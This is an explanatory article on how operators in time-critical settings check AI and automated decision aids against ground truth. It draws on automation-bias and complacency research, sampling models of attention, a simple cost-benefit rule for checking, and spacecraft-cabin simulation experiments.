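# How operators check AI guidance against the real situation in time-critical teams

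## What it means to check AI guidance against the situation

Pilots, control-room operators, rescue coordinators and emergency doctors often receive advice from a machine about a situation they can at least partly observe themselves. The machine may be a warning light, a program that names a likely fault, or a language model that reads out the next step of a procedure. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with equipment, call any such system an aid. The actual condition of the patient, plant, vehicle or scene is the ground truth. Operators check, or verify, an aid's advice when they compare it with evidence that does not come from the aid before they act.

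Organisations that install AI aids usually keep a person in charge, partly to catch the aid's mistakes. They assume that this person will check the aid's guidance, but that is less certain in time-critical work, because the fire keeps burning or the patient keeps bleeding during the check. An operator can check and still go wrong, or skip the check and be right, so the common claim that checking decides whether an aid makes such work safer needs testing.

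### One check, step by step

A laboratory simulation of a spacecraft cabin shows unusually clearly how operators check a diagnosis, because they must request each piece of evidence separately. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) put engineering students in charge of a life-support system that normally runs itself. Nine malfunctions can affect its oxygen or nitrogen supply, including a blocked valve, a leaking valve and a defective sensor. When one occurs, a master alarm lights up, a clock starts counting, and an automated aid displays a diagnosis. Tank levels, flow rates and graphs of recent values stay hidden until the student clicks on them, and each then appears for ten seconds.

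Suppose the AI diagnoses a blocked oxygen valve. The operator first identifies which valve and which failure the advice refers to, since a blocked valve and a leaking one need different repairs. The operator then predicts the readings. If the valve is blocked, almost no oxygen should be passing the flow meter, the tank should have stopped emptying, and the graph of cabin oxygen should slope downward. Finally, the operator opens those readings and compares them with the prediction.

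A falling oxygen graph alone would prove little, because a leak can also lower the oxygen in the cabin. But a leak would keep draining the tank. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) point out in *Misuse of automation*, a study with the same simulation, that the relation between readings distinguishes similar faults. Two to four readings are enough for most faults, but for the most complex ones the operator also has to intervene in the system and watch what changes.

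After the comparison, the operator follows the advice, rejects it or asks for help. In the simulation, a repair takes 60 seconds, during which the student controls the affected subsystem by hand. If the student orders the wrong repair, the warning light stays red and the student continues manual control until a correct repair is complete. In a real control room, the operator might also ask a colleague to read a gauge or ask the aid another question. The aid's second answer may clarify the first, but it isn't a check because the evidence still comes from the aid.

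The last step is to return to monitoring the whole system, which includes checking whether the repair worked. In an earlier version of the simulation, the aid displays a success message after a repair, but the operator still has to confirm that every value is back in its target range before switching off the alarm mode.

### What kinds of aid this covers

Aids differ in how much of the work they take over. A simple alarm indicates only that something is wrong. Manzey and colleagues compared three aids that did more: one gave a diagnosis, one also listed actions to take, and one carried out the whole repair once the student confirmed it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), a philosophical analysis that draws on the experiments, also includes more recent systems, such as diagnostic algorithms in medicine, AI assistants that summarise intelligence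 reports, and chatbots that guide people through procedures.

Some kinds of AI guidance contain much more to check than others. An alarm signals only that some value is out of range. Spoken or written instructions from a language model can combine a diagnosis, a dose and an order of steps, and a reading that confirms the diagnosis doesn't test the dose. It can also be harder to judge whether the model's answer is independent of the operator's own view. If a doctor leaves out a symptom when describing a patient to a chatbot, the answer won't account for that symptom. Agreement between the answer and the doctor's first impression is then weak evidence that either is right, since both rest on the same description.

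### Checking and scanning

A check tests advice the aid has given, so it protects against a commission error, which is following wrong advice. It does not reveal problems the aid never reported. To find those, the operator has to scan, which means repeatedly looking over the surroundings and instruments whether or not the aid has produced a message. Scanning protects against an omission error, which is missing a problem because the aid did not report it. Jovchevski and colleagues give the example of a pilot on autopilot who fails to correct a drift in altitude because no alert sounds, although the altimeter and the flight plan plainly disagree.

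The distinction matters because operators can be careful in one activity and careless in the other. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained students on the cabin simulation and warned all of them that the aid could fail. During training, the aid failed to report two of ten faults for half of the students and worked perfectly for the other half. In the test, students who had seen the aid miss faults requested about 19 readings a minute in quiet periods, compared with about 14 for the others. When the aid first missed a fault in the test, 18 percent of them also overlooked it, compared with 80 percent of the others.

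But their checks of the aid's diagnoses were no better. Both groups opened on average about 60 percent of the readings relevant to a diagnosis. When the aid finally gave a wrong diagnosis, about three-quarters of all participants followed it, and the groups did not differ. An earlier experiment from the same Berlin laboratory had found roughly the opposite. Students who met wrong diagnoses in training later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not monitor more while the aid was silent.

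The 2008 result needs some caution because the analysis included just 23 students. More scanning went with fewer omissions when the groups were compared, but not when individuals were: students who noticed the first fault the aid missed did not scan measurably differently from those who overlooked it. The advantage had also nearly vanished by the second such fault, which 22 percent of the group with the flawless training overlooked, against 18 percent of the other group. They had apparently learned from one miss during the test what the others had learned in training. The experiment supports fairly well the conclusion that trust in an aid's alarms and trust in its diagnoses can change independently, even when one device supplies both.

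Research on simple warning systems makes a related distinction between compliance, which means acting when the warning sounds, and reliance, which means taking its silence as a sign that all is well. Silence from a chatbot that answers only when asked has no such meaning. The chatbot can still lead to an omission error if its answer leaves out a necessary step and the operator treats the answer as complete.

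### How scanning builds situation awareness

The usual account of what scanning achieves is the three-level model of situation awareness that human factors engineer Mica Endsley set out in 1995. At the lowest level, perception, the operator notices the relevant elements, such as the tank level, the patient's breathing, or the aircraft on the left. At the next level, comprehension, the operator understands what these elements together mean for the task. At the highest level, projection, the operator anticipates what the situation will soon be.

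Scanning supports each level of situation awareness differently. A single look at the oxygen gauge gives the operator a value, which is perception. If the operator checks the tank and the flow meter within a few seconds of each other, the readings are close enough in time to compare, and the operator can recognize a blocked or leaking valve, which is comprehension. Projection requires repeated looks, because the operator needs a rate of change, such as from two readings a minute apart, to estimate how long the cabin air will remain safe.

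An operator who has kept this picture up to date should also find it easier to check a recommendation. Someone who knows what the readings were before the alarm should make the prediction faster and be more likely to notice when a recommendation is odd. This is plausible, but the cabin experiment does not directly support it. Bahner and colleagues found that students who followed the wrong diagnosis had scanned about as much in quiet periods as those who rejected it. Clicks are a crude measure of awareness, though, because a student can open many readings and understand little of them.

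### Automation bias and complacency

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term automation bias in 1996 to describe using an aid's output as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The heuristic, or mental shortcut, is to rely on the aid's message, or the absence of one, instead of searching for information oneself. This can lead to both commission and omission errors.

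Researchers disagree about why people do this. Skitka and her colleagues stressed that people tend to put no more thought into a decision than they feel they must. Parasuraman and Manzey's (2010) review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, put more weight on attention and on excessive trust in the aid. Both explanations may apply to the same operator, but they point to different weaknesses. An operator who is saving effort may check once the evidence is easy to get, whereas one who thinks the aid is superior may see contrary evidence and still discount it.

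Complacency is the related habit of looking at the underlying information less often or less fully than the task requires because an aid is present. Infrequent looking alone does not show complacency, since someone who seldom looks at a gauge that seldom changes may be dividing attention sensibly. To measure complacency, researchers therefore need a standard for how much looking the task requires that does not depend on the outcome. Bahner and colleagues worked out in advance which readings a careful operator would need for each diagnosis, then scored the share of those readings that each student opened.

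According to Parasuraman and Manzey, complacency arises when several tasks compete for the operator's attention, and it affects experts as well as beginners. Automation bias can also occur without a heavy workload. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found the bias in people with only one task, such as reading a heart trace alongside a computer's interpretation.

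### Not looking, and looking but following anyway

Jovchevski and colleagues divide automation bias into a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, which they compare to negligence, the operator follows the aid without consulting available contrary evidence. In the strong form, the operator knows of the contrary evidence but follows the aid anyway. They describe this as deference, in which the operator gives the aid's output more authority than his or her own judgment.

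Their main example of strong bias is an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues (2025), in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the experts abandoned their own view for a conflicting AI recommendation. They gave up a correct evaluation for a wrong one in 38 of these cases and became more accurate in the other 29.

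Jovchevski and colleagues argue that trust is excessive when it exceeds what the system's actual performance warrants, however confident or hesitant the person feels. This is their reply to an objection raised by those 29 cases, that an unsure expert may reasonably defer to a system they know is usually good. They describe a loan officer who knows that a scoring system was trained on too few people with irregular incomes, yet accepts its assessment of such an applicant because it has generally done well. The officer's low confidence does not excuse the decision, because there was a specific reason to doubt the system in this case.

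The reply works for the loan officer. It is less convincing for the pathologists, because the experiment sorted their decisions by outcome, which an expert at the microscope does not yet know. Some of the 38 harmful switches may have been reasonable decisions that turned out wrong. A trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) provides better evidence that strong bias exists. Players judged how likely a partner was to cooperate, and some then received advice. Among players who had judged cooperation very unlikely, 6 percent of those without advice cooperated anyway. With encouraging advice labelled as coming from an AI, 44 percent did, while the same kind of advice from a human expert had no significant effect. However, this was a laboratory game that involved no patients or alarms.

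Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deferring to an AI system can be rational when it reliably outperforms people at a task they cannot verify, or cannot verify in a reasonable amount of time. They also set aside the case of a doctor who follows a prescribing system for fear of professional sanctions, and who may not trust the system at all.

### What a check needs in order to work

An operator can catch a wrong recommendation by checking it only if an independent source of evidence exists and the operator can reach it in time, looks at it, and takes it in. Time pressure and shared work affect each of these four conditions differently.

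A source is independent if its errors do not share a cause with the aid's errors. If a broken flow sensor has misled the aid in the simulated cabin, reading the same sensor will repeat the mistake, but checking the tank level may reveal it. Time pressure reduces the number of usable sources, because slow ones such as a laboratory blood test may take too long. Teammates can provide other sources, as when a paramedic beside the patient sees things that a coordinator at a desk cannot. A second coordinator who has read the same screen provides no new evidence, even though their agreement makes the team more confident.

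Jovchevski and colleagues argue that an operator may be unable to reach a source in time even when it is technically available, because the display buries it or the workload leaves no room to find it. On their account, following wrong guidance is automation bias only if a person with the right expertise could have recognised the contradiction with reasonable effort. This shifts attention from the operator's habits to the people who designed the display and set the workload.

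In a team, checking AI guidance often means reaching the person who has the evidence. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, examined 53 papers and sorted the teams in them into five types, using features such as how much members depend on one another and how information travels. In some teams everyone can speak to everyone, while in others all messages pass through one central member, which can delay an observation from the scene that contradicts the guidance. Where one member must finish before the next can begin, a single check delays everyone further along. Hughes and Habli question whether findings carry over from one type of team to another, so results from one student at one screen may not apply to a trauma team.

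Of the conditions for checking, looking at the evidence is the one that complacency directly undermines. Under time pressure, an operator may open one reading when the diagnosis needs three, and that reading may fit several faults equally well. When a team shares the work, each member may assume that another has already looked. The team can prevent this by naming the person who checks, provided that person has access to the evidence.

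An operator may open every necessary reading and still not notice that the readings contradict the aid. Reichenbach and colleagues stopped the cabin simulation immediately after each student had decided about the final diagnosis, which was wrong. They asked what the aid had proposed, which readings the student had opened, and how those readings related to one another. From the answers, they could separate students who had skipped necessary readings from those who had opened everything but could not report what was there, a failure known as looking without seeing. A third case was a student who could report the contradiction but had followed the aid anyway, and only this case is clearly strong bias. Looking without seeing does not fit well as either weak or strong bias, because the operator consulted the evidence but never became aware of the conflict.

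Time pressure plausibly makes this failure more likely because operators have less time for each reading. A colleague may help by asking for a value aloud, because the operator has to register the number to answer. But an operator can report a flow rate correctly and still not notice that it rules out a blocked valve.

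## When a check is worth its time: the theory

In an emergency, even an effective check takes time the operator could spend acting. Whether the check is worth the delay depends on how likely the advice is to be wrong, how likely the check is to expose the error, and how much damage the error would do.

### A rule for one check

Let *a* be the chance that the advice is wrong, *d* the chance that a check reveals the error, *L* the loss from following wrong advice, and *c* the cost of the delay. A check prevents the loss only if the advice is wrong and the operator finds this out, and the chance of both is *a* × *d*. On average, then, the operator gains by checking when

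*a* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a control-room operator who acts on an aid's wrong diagnosis loses 600 seconds, because the real fault continues during the useless repair. Looking at the relevant gauges takes 5 seconds and exposes 60 percent of wrong diagnoses. If the aid is wrong 2 percent of the time, each check saves an average of 0.02 × 0.6 × 600 = 7.2 seconds, which is more than the 5 seconds it takes. If the aid is wrong 1 percent of the time, the average saving drops to 3.6 seconds, and the operator does better to act at once. The time saved equals the time spent checking at an error rate of about 1.4 percent, or one wrong diagnosis in 72.

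So a more reliable aid can make it reasonable to skip the check. With the 2 percent aid, an operator who always checks loses an average of 9.8 seconds per diagnosis, 5 from the check itself and 4.8 from errors the check misses. With the 1 percent aid, an operator who never checks loses an average of 6 seconds, even though they follow every wrong diagnosis.

The time worth spending on a check depends on the stakes. If a wrong recommendation would do ten times as much damage, the same 1 percent error rate justifies a check of up to 36 seconds. A doctor may therefore have good reason to check a drug dose, which can't be undone once injected, but to follow the same aid immediately on a step that is easy to reverse. The harm from delay also varies, since five seconds matter more when a patient is bleeding heavily.

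The rule also applies to each part of a check. Suppose one more reading takes 3 seconds and raises the chance of exposing an error from 60 to 80 percent. With the aid that is wrong 2 percent of the time, that reading saves an average of 2.4 seconds, less than the time it takes. An operator who opens only some of the relevant readings may therefore be using time well.

*a* is hard to know because the rule needs the chance that this particular piece of advice is wrong, and the operator usually knows at best an average. An aid that is wrong 1 percent of the time overall may be wrong 10 percent of the time when one of its sensors is drifting. A check then saves 36 seconds on average and is clearly worth making. An operator who has been scanning the instruments may notice the drift, but one who relies on the aid's overall record would skip the check when it is most useful.

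### Does checking decide whether an aid is safe?

To test the claim that checking decides safety, we need to compare the operator's errors with the aid to the same operator's errors without it. Let *v* be the share of advice that the operator checks and *h* the operator's error rate when working alone. When the aid is wrong, the operator avoids the error only by checking the advice, discovering that it is wrong, and then finding the right answer unaided. The error rate when the aid is wrong is therefore

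1 − *v* × *d* × (1 − *h*)

An operator who misses many of an aid's errors can still do better with the aid than without it. Suppose an operator is wrong 9 percent of the time when working alone, checks 90 percent of the aid's advice, and exposes half of the errors checked. This operator goes wrong in about 59 percent of the cases where the aid is wrong. But if the aid is wrong only 5 percent of the time, and the operator accepts all of its correct advice, the overall error rate is 5 percent of 59 percent, or about 3 percent, compared with 9 percent without the aid.

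The aid starts to do harm once its own error rate exceeds about 15 percent. If a better display or better training raised the chance of exposing an error from 50 to 90 percent, this threshold would rise to about 34 percent. The table gives the overall error rate for several aids. In every row, an operator without an aid is wrong 9 percent of the time.

| Aid's error rate | Operator never checks | Checks 90%, exposes half the errors | Checks 90%, exposes nine in ten |
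|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| 12% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 3.2% |
| 20% | 20.0% | 11.8% | 5.3% |
| 40% | 40.0% | 23.6% | 10.5% |

An aid that errs less often than the person helps even if nobody checks it, though checking still prevents errors. With the 20 percent aid, the operator may do better or worse than without it, depending on how good the checks are. With the 40 percent aid, even very good checks are not enough to make it helpful. So in this example, whether an aid helps depends on the quality of the checks if the aid is wrong between 9 and 34 percent of the time.

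These figures rest on two generous assumptions. The first is that the aid's errors fall on cases of ordinary difficulty for the operator. If the aid fails mostly on hard cases, and the operator working alone would get half of those wrong, then even an operator who exposes half the aid's errors goes wrong in about 78 percent of the cases where the aid errs, and the aid becomes harmful at an error rate of about 12 percent. The second is that all errors are equally bad. An aid that replaces many small mistakes with a few disasters could lower the error rate and still make the work more dangerous.

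### When a check leads the operator to reject good advice

The calculation so far also assumes that operators never reject correct advice, but they can misread a gauge or compare the advice with an outdated value. Let *f* be the chance that a check makes the operator reject correct advice and do something wrong instead. These errors add (1 − *a*) × *v* × *f* to the overall error rate.

Suppose an operator checks 90 percent of the advice from an aid that is wrong 5 percent of the time, and exposes half the errors in the advice checked. If the operator also wrongly rejects one in twenty of the correct recommendations checked, overall error rises from about 3 percent to about 7 percent. That is still below the unaided 9 percent, but it is worse than the 5 percent from following the aid blindly. Checking reduces errors here only if the operator rejects fewer than about 2.4 percent of the correct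 recommendations checked. For an aid that is wrong 1 percent of the time, the limit is about 0.5 percent, because there are 99 correct recommendations for every wrong one.

This complicates the advice to be more suspicious. Suppose suspicion raises the share of errors exposed from 50 to 90 percent, but also makes operators wrongly reject one in ten of the correct recommendations they check. An operator who checks 90 percent of the advice would then be wrong 9 percent of the time even with a perfect aid, as often as with no aid.

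Working through the problem again after a mismatch takes extra time, but it makes wrong rejections much less harmful because the operator may still reach the correct answer. If the operator then errs at the usual 9 percent rate, wrongly rejecting one in twenty correct recommendations adds only about 0.4 percentage points to the overall error rate.

The rule for a single check should also count the time lost to wrongful rejections. In the example with the 2 percent aid, a check saved only 2.2 seconds on balance. If a wrongful rejection also wastes 600 seconds, that gain disappears once checks lead the operator to reject about four in a thousand correct diagnoses.

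### How often to look at an instrument

An operator can apply the rule when the aid gives advice. Nothing similar prompts the operator to scan the instruments, so they need another way to decide how often to look at each one. In the 1960s, the psychologist John Senders proposed an answer based on signal theory. Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018) explain and test his answer in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*. To reconstruct a wave from separate readings, an observer needs at least two readings per cycle. If a gauge's fastest swings take ten seconds, the operator must therefore look at it at least every five seconds. If *W* is the frequency of the fastest swings, or bandwidth, the minimum rate is 2*W*.

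Senders had five students watch four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and press a key whenever a pointer crossed a limit. The number of looks per second rose almost linearly with bandwidth, with a slope of 2.44, fairly close to the predicted 2. In later experiments with six dials, the relation was again nearly linear, but the slope was only 0.61. According to the fitted line, students looked at the slowest dial more often than the theory required (about every 5 seconds instead of every 17) and at the fastest dial less often (about every 2 seconds instead of about every second).

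Senders suggested that people forget the state of a slow dial and look again to refresh their memory. They may also need fewer looks at a fast dial if they can see the pointer's speed as well as its position. In theory, this halves the required rate of looking, but it doesn't explain why the experiments with four and six dials gave such different slopes.

Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 students and a modern eye tracker. They could record where the pointers were at each look, which was not possible with the equipment of the 1960s. The relation between looking and bandwidth closely resembled the one Senders found, but the students did not look at regular intervals. The chance that they looked at a dial depended on its pointer's current angle and speed. This is sensible, since a pointer close to its limit may soon cross it.

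An earlier model by Jaime Carbonell described looking in this way. While an operator looks at one instrument, the chance grows that another will cross its limit unseen. The best instrument to check is the one with the greatest risk, which is the chance of a crossing multiplied by the harm it would do. This is close to the rule for checking advice, with the delay counted as the risk of missing something elsewhere.

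Either model works well for a tank that slowly empties, because each look helps the operator decide when to look next. Both work less well for an aid that fails without warning. A wrong diagnosis appears on the screen in the same form as a correct one, so the operator can't see an error approaching the way they can see the tank level fall.

### When infrequent looking is not complacency

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki used sampling theory to argue that operators who look infrequently are not necessarily complacent. Experimenters had often inferred complacency when a participant missed a failure. But an operator with several tasks has to divide attention among them, and even one who does this in the best possible way will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure occurs. A miss is therefore weak evidence of complacency unless the researcher has worked out the best rate of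 looking and the operator looked less often than that.

They also objected to blaming the operator, writing that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article about the use of the term in accident reports). If a control room has more displays than one person can watch, telling that person to be more vigilant will not solve the problem.

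Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, tried to supply the missing standard. In their flight simulation, participants steered a marker by hand, managed fuel levels and monitored an automated system that corrected most malfunctions but missed some. They measured how much performance on each task suffered depending on how often participants looked at it, then calculated the division of attention with the smallest total loss in performance. This meant looking at the automated system about every 4.3 seconds, the steering task every 1.5 seconds and the fuel every 8.5 seconds.

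Bagheri and Jamieson then compared this standard with the behaviour of 24 participants from an earlier experiment. Those whose automation consistently handled 87.5 percent of malfunctions looked at it less often than the calculation required and missed more of its failures. Complacency should grow as people get used to a reliable system, but these participants' monitoring moved closer to the optimum over the later part of the experiment. Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that complacency was not a good explanation for the poor monitoring.

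Their calculation also gave nearly the same best rate of looking for an aid that handled 87.5 percent of malfunctions as for one that handled 56.25 percent. This seems to contradict the rule for checking, under which a more reliable aid deserves fewer checks. The rates were close because the calculation scored misses as the percentage of failures that a participant overlooked, so missing one of the two failures in a session with the better aid counted for more than missing one of the seven with the worse aid. If each missed failure does the same damage, the better aid should get fewer looks. Researchers who want to measure complacency therefore have to decide how to weigh a miss before they can say how much looking was enough.

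### What draws attention

People don't calculate an optimum while they work. Christopher Wickens, a psychologist who studies attention in cockpits, developed a model of where they actually look. It has four parts, whose initials give it the name SEEV:

- Salience is how much something stands out, such as a flashing light on a dark panel.
- Effort is the eye or head movement needed to look at it.
- Expectancy is how likely the viewer thinks it is that something there has changed.
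- Value is how much the information matters to the task, or how costly it would be to miss.

Expectancy and value are good reasons to look, and they roughly correspond to the chance of an error and the loss from it in the rule for checking. Effort corresponds to the time a check takes. Salience has no equivalent in the rule. A bright message from the aid attracts attention whether or not it is correct, while the tank level that contradicts it may be a small number in a corner. Designers can reduce this imbalance by placing the relevant readings beside the advice. When Eisma and colleagues moved the fastest dials from the edges of the display to the middle, how often participants looked came closer to the rate required under signal theory.

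The model predicts the general pattern of where people look well. Wickens, Sebok and colleagues report a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual attention to different areas in a realistic simulation of an automated Boeing 747 cockpit. But a pilot can divide attention across the panel much as the model predicts and still miss the one reading that contradicts the autopilot. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) therefore developed a version that predicts whether pilots will notice an unexpected event, and set out to test it against results from 25 studies of such misses.

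### How good experience reduces checking

Expectancy depends on experience, and an aid that keeps being right gives the operator less and less reason to expect an error. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review built this into a model of complacency in which the aid's reliability, the operator's attitudes and the pressure of other tasks together affect how much attention the operator gives to the information behind the advice. If the operator looks less and the aid is right, the operator saves effort and nothing goes wrong, which makes it more tempting to look less next time. If the aid fails and the operator notices, trust falls and checking recovers.

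Some of this decline is ordinary learning. A long record of correct advice is evidence that the aid is reliable, and a reliable aid needs fewer checks. But people may draw this conclusion long before the evidence supports it. In the control-room example, checking stopped being worthwhile when the aid was wrong less than 1.4 percent of the time. An aid with exactly that error rate would give twenty correct diagnoses in a row about three times out of four, and many worse aids could also produce such a run. A run would have to reach about 215 correct diagnoses before an aid with that error rate or a higher one had less than a 5 percent chance of producing it. Operators who don't check also learn more slowly, since they may never discover that some of the advice they followed was wrong.

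Reichenbach and colleagues designed their cabin experiment partly to test the two halves of this loop. Among students who worked through a series of correct diagnoses, trust in the aid rose at first, but checking did not fall significantly over two hours and twenty faults. Students were also no more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis after twenty correct ones than after five. A single wrong diagnosis at the start had a much clearer effect. Students who had received one later opened 97 percent of the readings they needed, compared with 92 percent for the others, and 2 of 44 followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of 44 of the others.

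So the experiment is better evidence for the effect of failure than for the gradual effect of success. Two hours may be too short for the habit to develop, whereas a pilot or nurse may use the same aid for years. The experimenters had also told every student to cross-check each diagnosis, which may have discouraged the habit.

### When disagreeing takes more effort

Whether people challenge an aid depends not only on their experience but also on what happens after they disagree with it, because rejecting advice often creates extra work, such as finding another answer or writing down a reason. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a randomised experiment with 2,784 online participants. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a value that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, although the researchers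 had chosen the values themselves to control the errors. Participants had to say whether each value was correct. Half only had to mark a value as wrong if they rejected it, while the other half also had to enter the right one.

Participants who had to enter the right value accepted more of the AI's errors but rejected fewer of its correct values. These effects roughly cancelled out. Accuracy was 68 percent when participants had to supply a correction and 66 percent when they did not, and the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics and the time they spent.

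The balance might be quite different with a more accurate aid. Beck and colleagues scored each person on seven suggestions, four of which were wrong, so participants had many errors to catch and few correct values to reject by mistake. Reducing wrongful rejections would matter far more with an aid that is wrong 5 percent of the time. If people responded in the same way, making disagreement harder could even improve accuracy. The same caution applies to the finding that participants with negative attitudes towards AI were more accurate. They accepted fewer wrong values but also rejected more correct ones, which helps most when the AI is often wrong.

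The experiment cannot show why people accepted more errors when correction took work. Some may have looked less carefully. Others may have checked and noticed that a value was wrong, but not acted on it because they would have had to find the right one. No group worked without AI suggestions, so the results also don't show whether the suggestions helped. And nobody was working in an emergency, where the time needed to find another answer would matter much more.

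Beck and colleagues also offered half of the participants a chance to win a bonus for accuracy, which made no meaningful difference. The knowledge needed to spot an error mattered more. Participants caught 82 percent of wrong digits and about 77 percent of values the AI had taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 percent of errors they could spot only by understanding the reporting rules.

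## Control-room experiments that record what operators look up

The online experiment with emissions tables recorded which values people accepted, but not what they looked at first. The spacecraft cabin simulation, AutoCAMS, can record this because the computer logs every click that opens a reading. It is named after the Cabin Air Management System, an older program that psychologists wrote to study complex work under stress. Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology have used AutoCAMS in a series of experiments where an aid diagnoses faults correctly for a while and then gets one wrong.

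### What counts as a complete check

Students operating AutoCAMS have other work besides repairs. They must record the cabin's carbon dioxide level once a minute. About twice a minute, a symbol appears at random, and they must click it as fast as possible, supposedly to test the connection with the spacecraft. Both tasks continue during a fault, so checking a diagnosis leaves less time for them.

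To judge whether a check was complete, Manzey and colleagues made two lists of readings for each fault in advance. The necessary readings settle the diagnosis. The relevant readings include these and others that are useful but not essential. The easiest faults have two necessary readings, and the moderately difficult ones have three or four. The hardest require two readings and two interventions to tell two possible faults apart. The score counts only what the student does between the alarm and the first repair order.

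Some of the published figures look more different than they are because they are based on different lists of readings. Bahner and colleagues found that students opened about 60 percent of the relevant readings for a diagnosis, while the later experiments report figures above 90 percent for the necessary readings. The later students may have been more careful, but the two percentages don't show whether they were.

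### The first wrong diagnosis

In the first of their two experiments, Manzey and colleagues divided 56 engineering students into four groups of 14. One group diagnosed every fault by hand. Each of the other groups used one of the three aids, which ranged from one that only gave a diagnosis to one that did the whole repair. All the students spent the first day learning to diagnose faults by hand and passed a test on it.

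On the second day the students worked through five 40-minute blocks, with six faults in each. Everyone worked by hand in the first and last blocks. In the three blocks between, the aids diagnosed 18 faults in a row correctly, then misdiagnosed a nineteenth at the end of the fourth block. The experimenters had told the students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

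The aids helped as long as they were right. Students who had correctly diagnosed between 81 and 86 percent of faults by hand diagnosed about 100 percent with an aid, while the manual group reached 91 percent through practice. The aid that did the whole repair was the most useful. Students using it ordered the correct repair after about 21 seconds on average, compared with 28 seconds for the other two aided groups, and kept the oxygen level under better control.

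The aided students also kept checking. On average they opened 93.5 percent of the necessary readings, and this figure did not fall over the three blocks. They gradually opened fewer of the readings that were relevant but not necessary. Manzey and colleagues regard this as an improvement in technique. The rule for a single check supports their view, since a reading that adds little to the chance of exposing an error is the right one to leave out.

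Students checked less completely when checking took more work. They made 97.6 percent of the necessary checks for the easiest faults, 93.1 percent for the medium ones and 91.1 percent for the hardest. On the hardest faults, the group whose aid did the whole repair checked clearly less completely than the other two groups. Most of that group opened the readings but skipped the interventions that would have distinguished the two possible faults. Manzey and colleagues suggest that these students, who never had to operate the controls after confirming a diagnosis, had also stopped operating them to check it.

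An earlier AutoCAMS experiment by Lorenz and colleagues (2002) found the opposite. Its most automated aid carried out a repair unless the operator vetoed it within a fixed time. Operators with this aid spent longer cross-checking than those who had to make the repair themselves, and they coped better when the automation later failed completely. They couldn't start the repair sooner by agreeing early, so they had little to gain from a hasty check. Manzey and colleagues caution that strong practice effects and differences in time pressure make the older result hard to interpret. Still, both experiments fit the idea that people check less when a quick confirmation gets the job done sooner.

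The wrong diagnosis then misled 6 of the 14 students whose aid gave only a diagnosis, 7 of the 14 whose aid also listed actions, and 5 of the 14 whose aid did everything. These differences are far too small to show that one aid was more dangerous than another. The aided students differed much more from the manual group, in which 13 of 14 students diagnosed the same fault correctly. If the aids had made no difference, a gap at least this wide in the same direction would arise by chance about once in 80 experiments.

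So the fault itself was not especially hard, and the aided students still had the ability to diagnose it. In the next block, without the aid, they diagnosed faults about as accurately as at the start of the day, and faster. But students whose aid had done the whole repair controlled the oxygen level by hand slightly worse than in the first block, while the other aided students had improved considerably.

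In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) used another process-control simulation to compare losing an aid with receiving wrong advice from it. After several trials with a perfect aid, one group suddenly lost it and another received wrong advice. A third group worked without an aid. Both kinds of failure made diagnosis slower and less accurate, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. Earlier comparisons had left open whether participants expected one kind of failure more than the other. In this study, both kinds came unexpectedly after a run of correct advice.

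Wickens and colleagues recommend that aids indicate when their confidence is low. This would help with errors the aid makes in doubtful cases, but it would not warn operators about a wrong diagnosis made with high confidence.

The students in Berlin still did better with the aid than without it. With an error rate of 9 percent on the ordinary faults, a student in the manual group misdiagnosed on average about 1.7 of the 19 faults in the three middle blocks. An aided student misdiagnosed about 0.4, nearly all of it on the one fault where the aid was wrong. A wrong repair order in AutoCAMS mostly wastes time, so the aid was clearly better than no aid. In a plant where that one wrong repair could do irreversible damage, an aid with the same error rates might do more harm than good.

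### Opening a reading without taking it in

Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. The other seven had left out at least one necessary reading. Overall, the students who followed the diagnosis had not opened significantly fewer necessary readings than those who rejected it.

During the 18 correct diagnoses, students who later rejected the wrong diagnosis and students who followed it had spent about equally long on each reading. On the wrong one, those who rejected it slowed down sharply, as one would expect of someone trying to make sense of a number that doesn't fit. Those who followed it kept to their usual pace.

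Manzey and colleagues concluded that many of these students had probably looked at the readings without taking them in. Someone who notices a contradiction and decides to trust the aid should hesitate at least briefly, and these students showed no sign of hesitating. They are also unlikely to have misunderstood the readings, because their training had been thorough and the values unequivocally contradicted the diagnosis.

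However, the students who caught the error may have spent longer on each reading because they had already noticed it, so the result doesn't show that telling people to read more slowly would help. A student could also conceivably notice an odd value and dismiss it within a second, so a short reading time doesn't prove that the student missed it.

Manzey and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, which Reichenbach and colleagues had reported first. All 88 students used the aid that did the whole repair. The researchers stopped the simulation after the final wrong diagnosis and questioned the students about the readings.

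Eleven students followed the wrong diagnosis, and six of them had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four of these could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, when it had been much lower. The fourth could not recall how two of the readings related, although the log showed that he had looked at both. Only one of the eleven knew that the evidence contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and he could give no clear reason.

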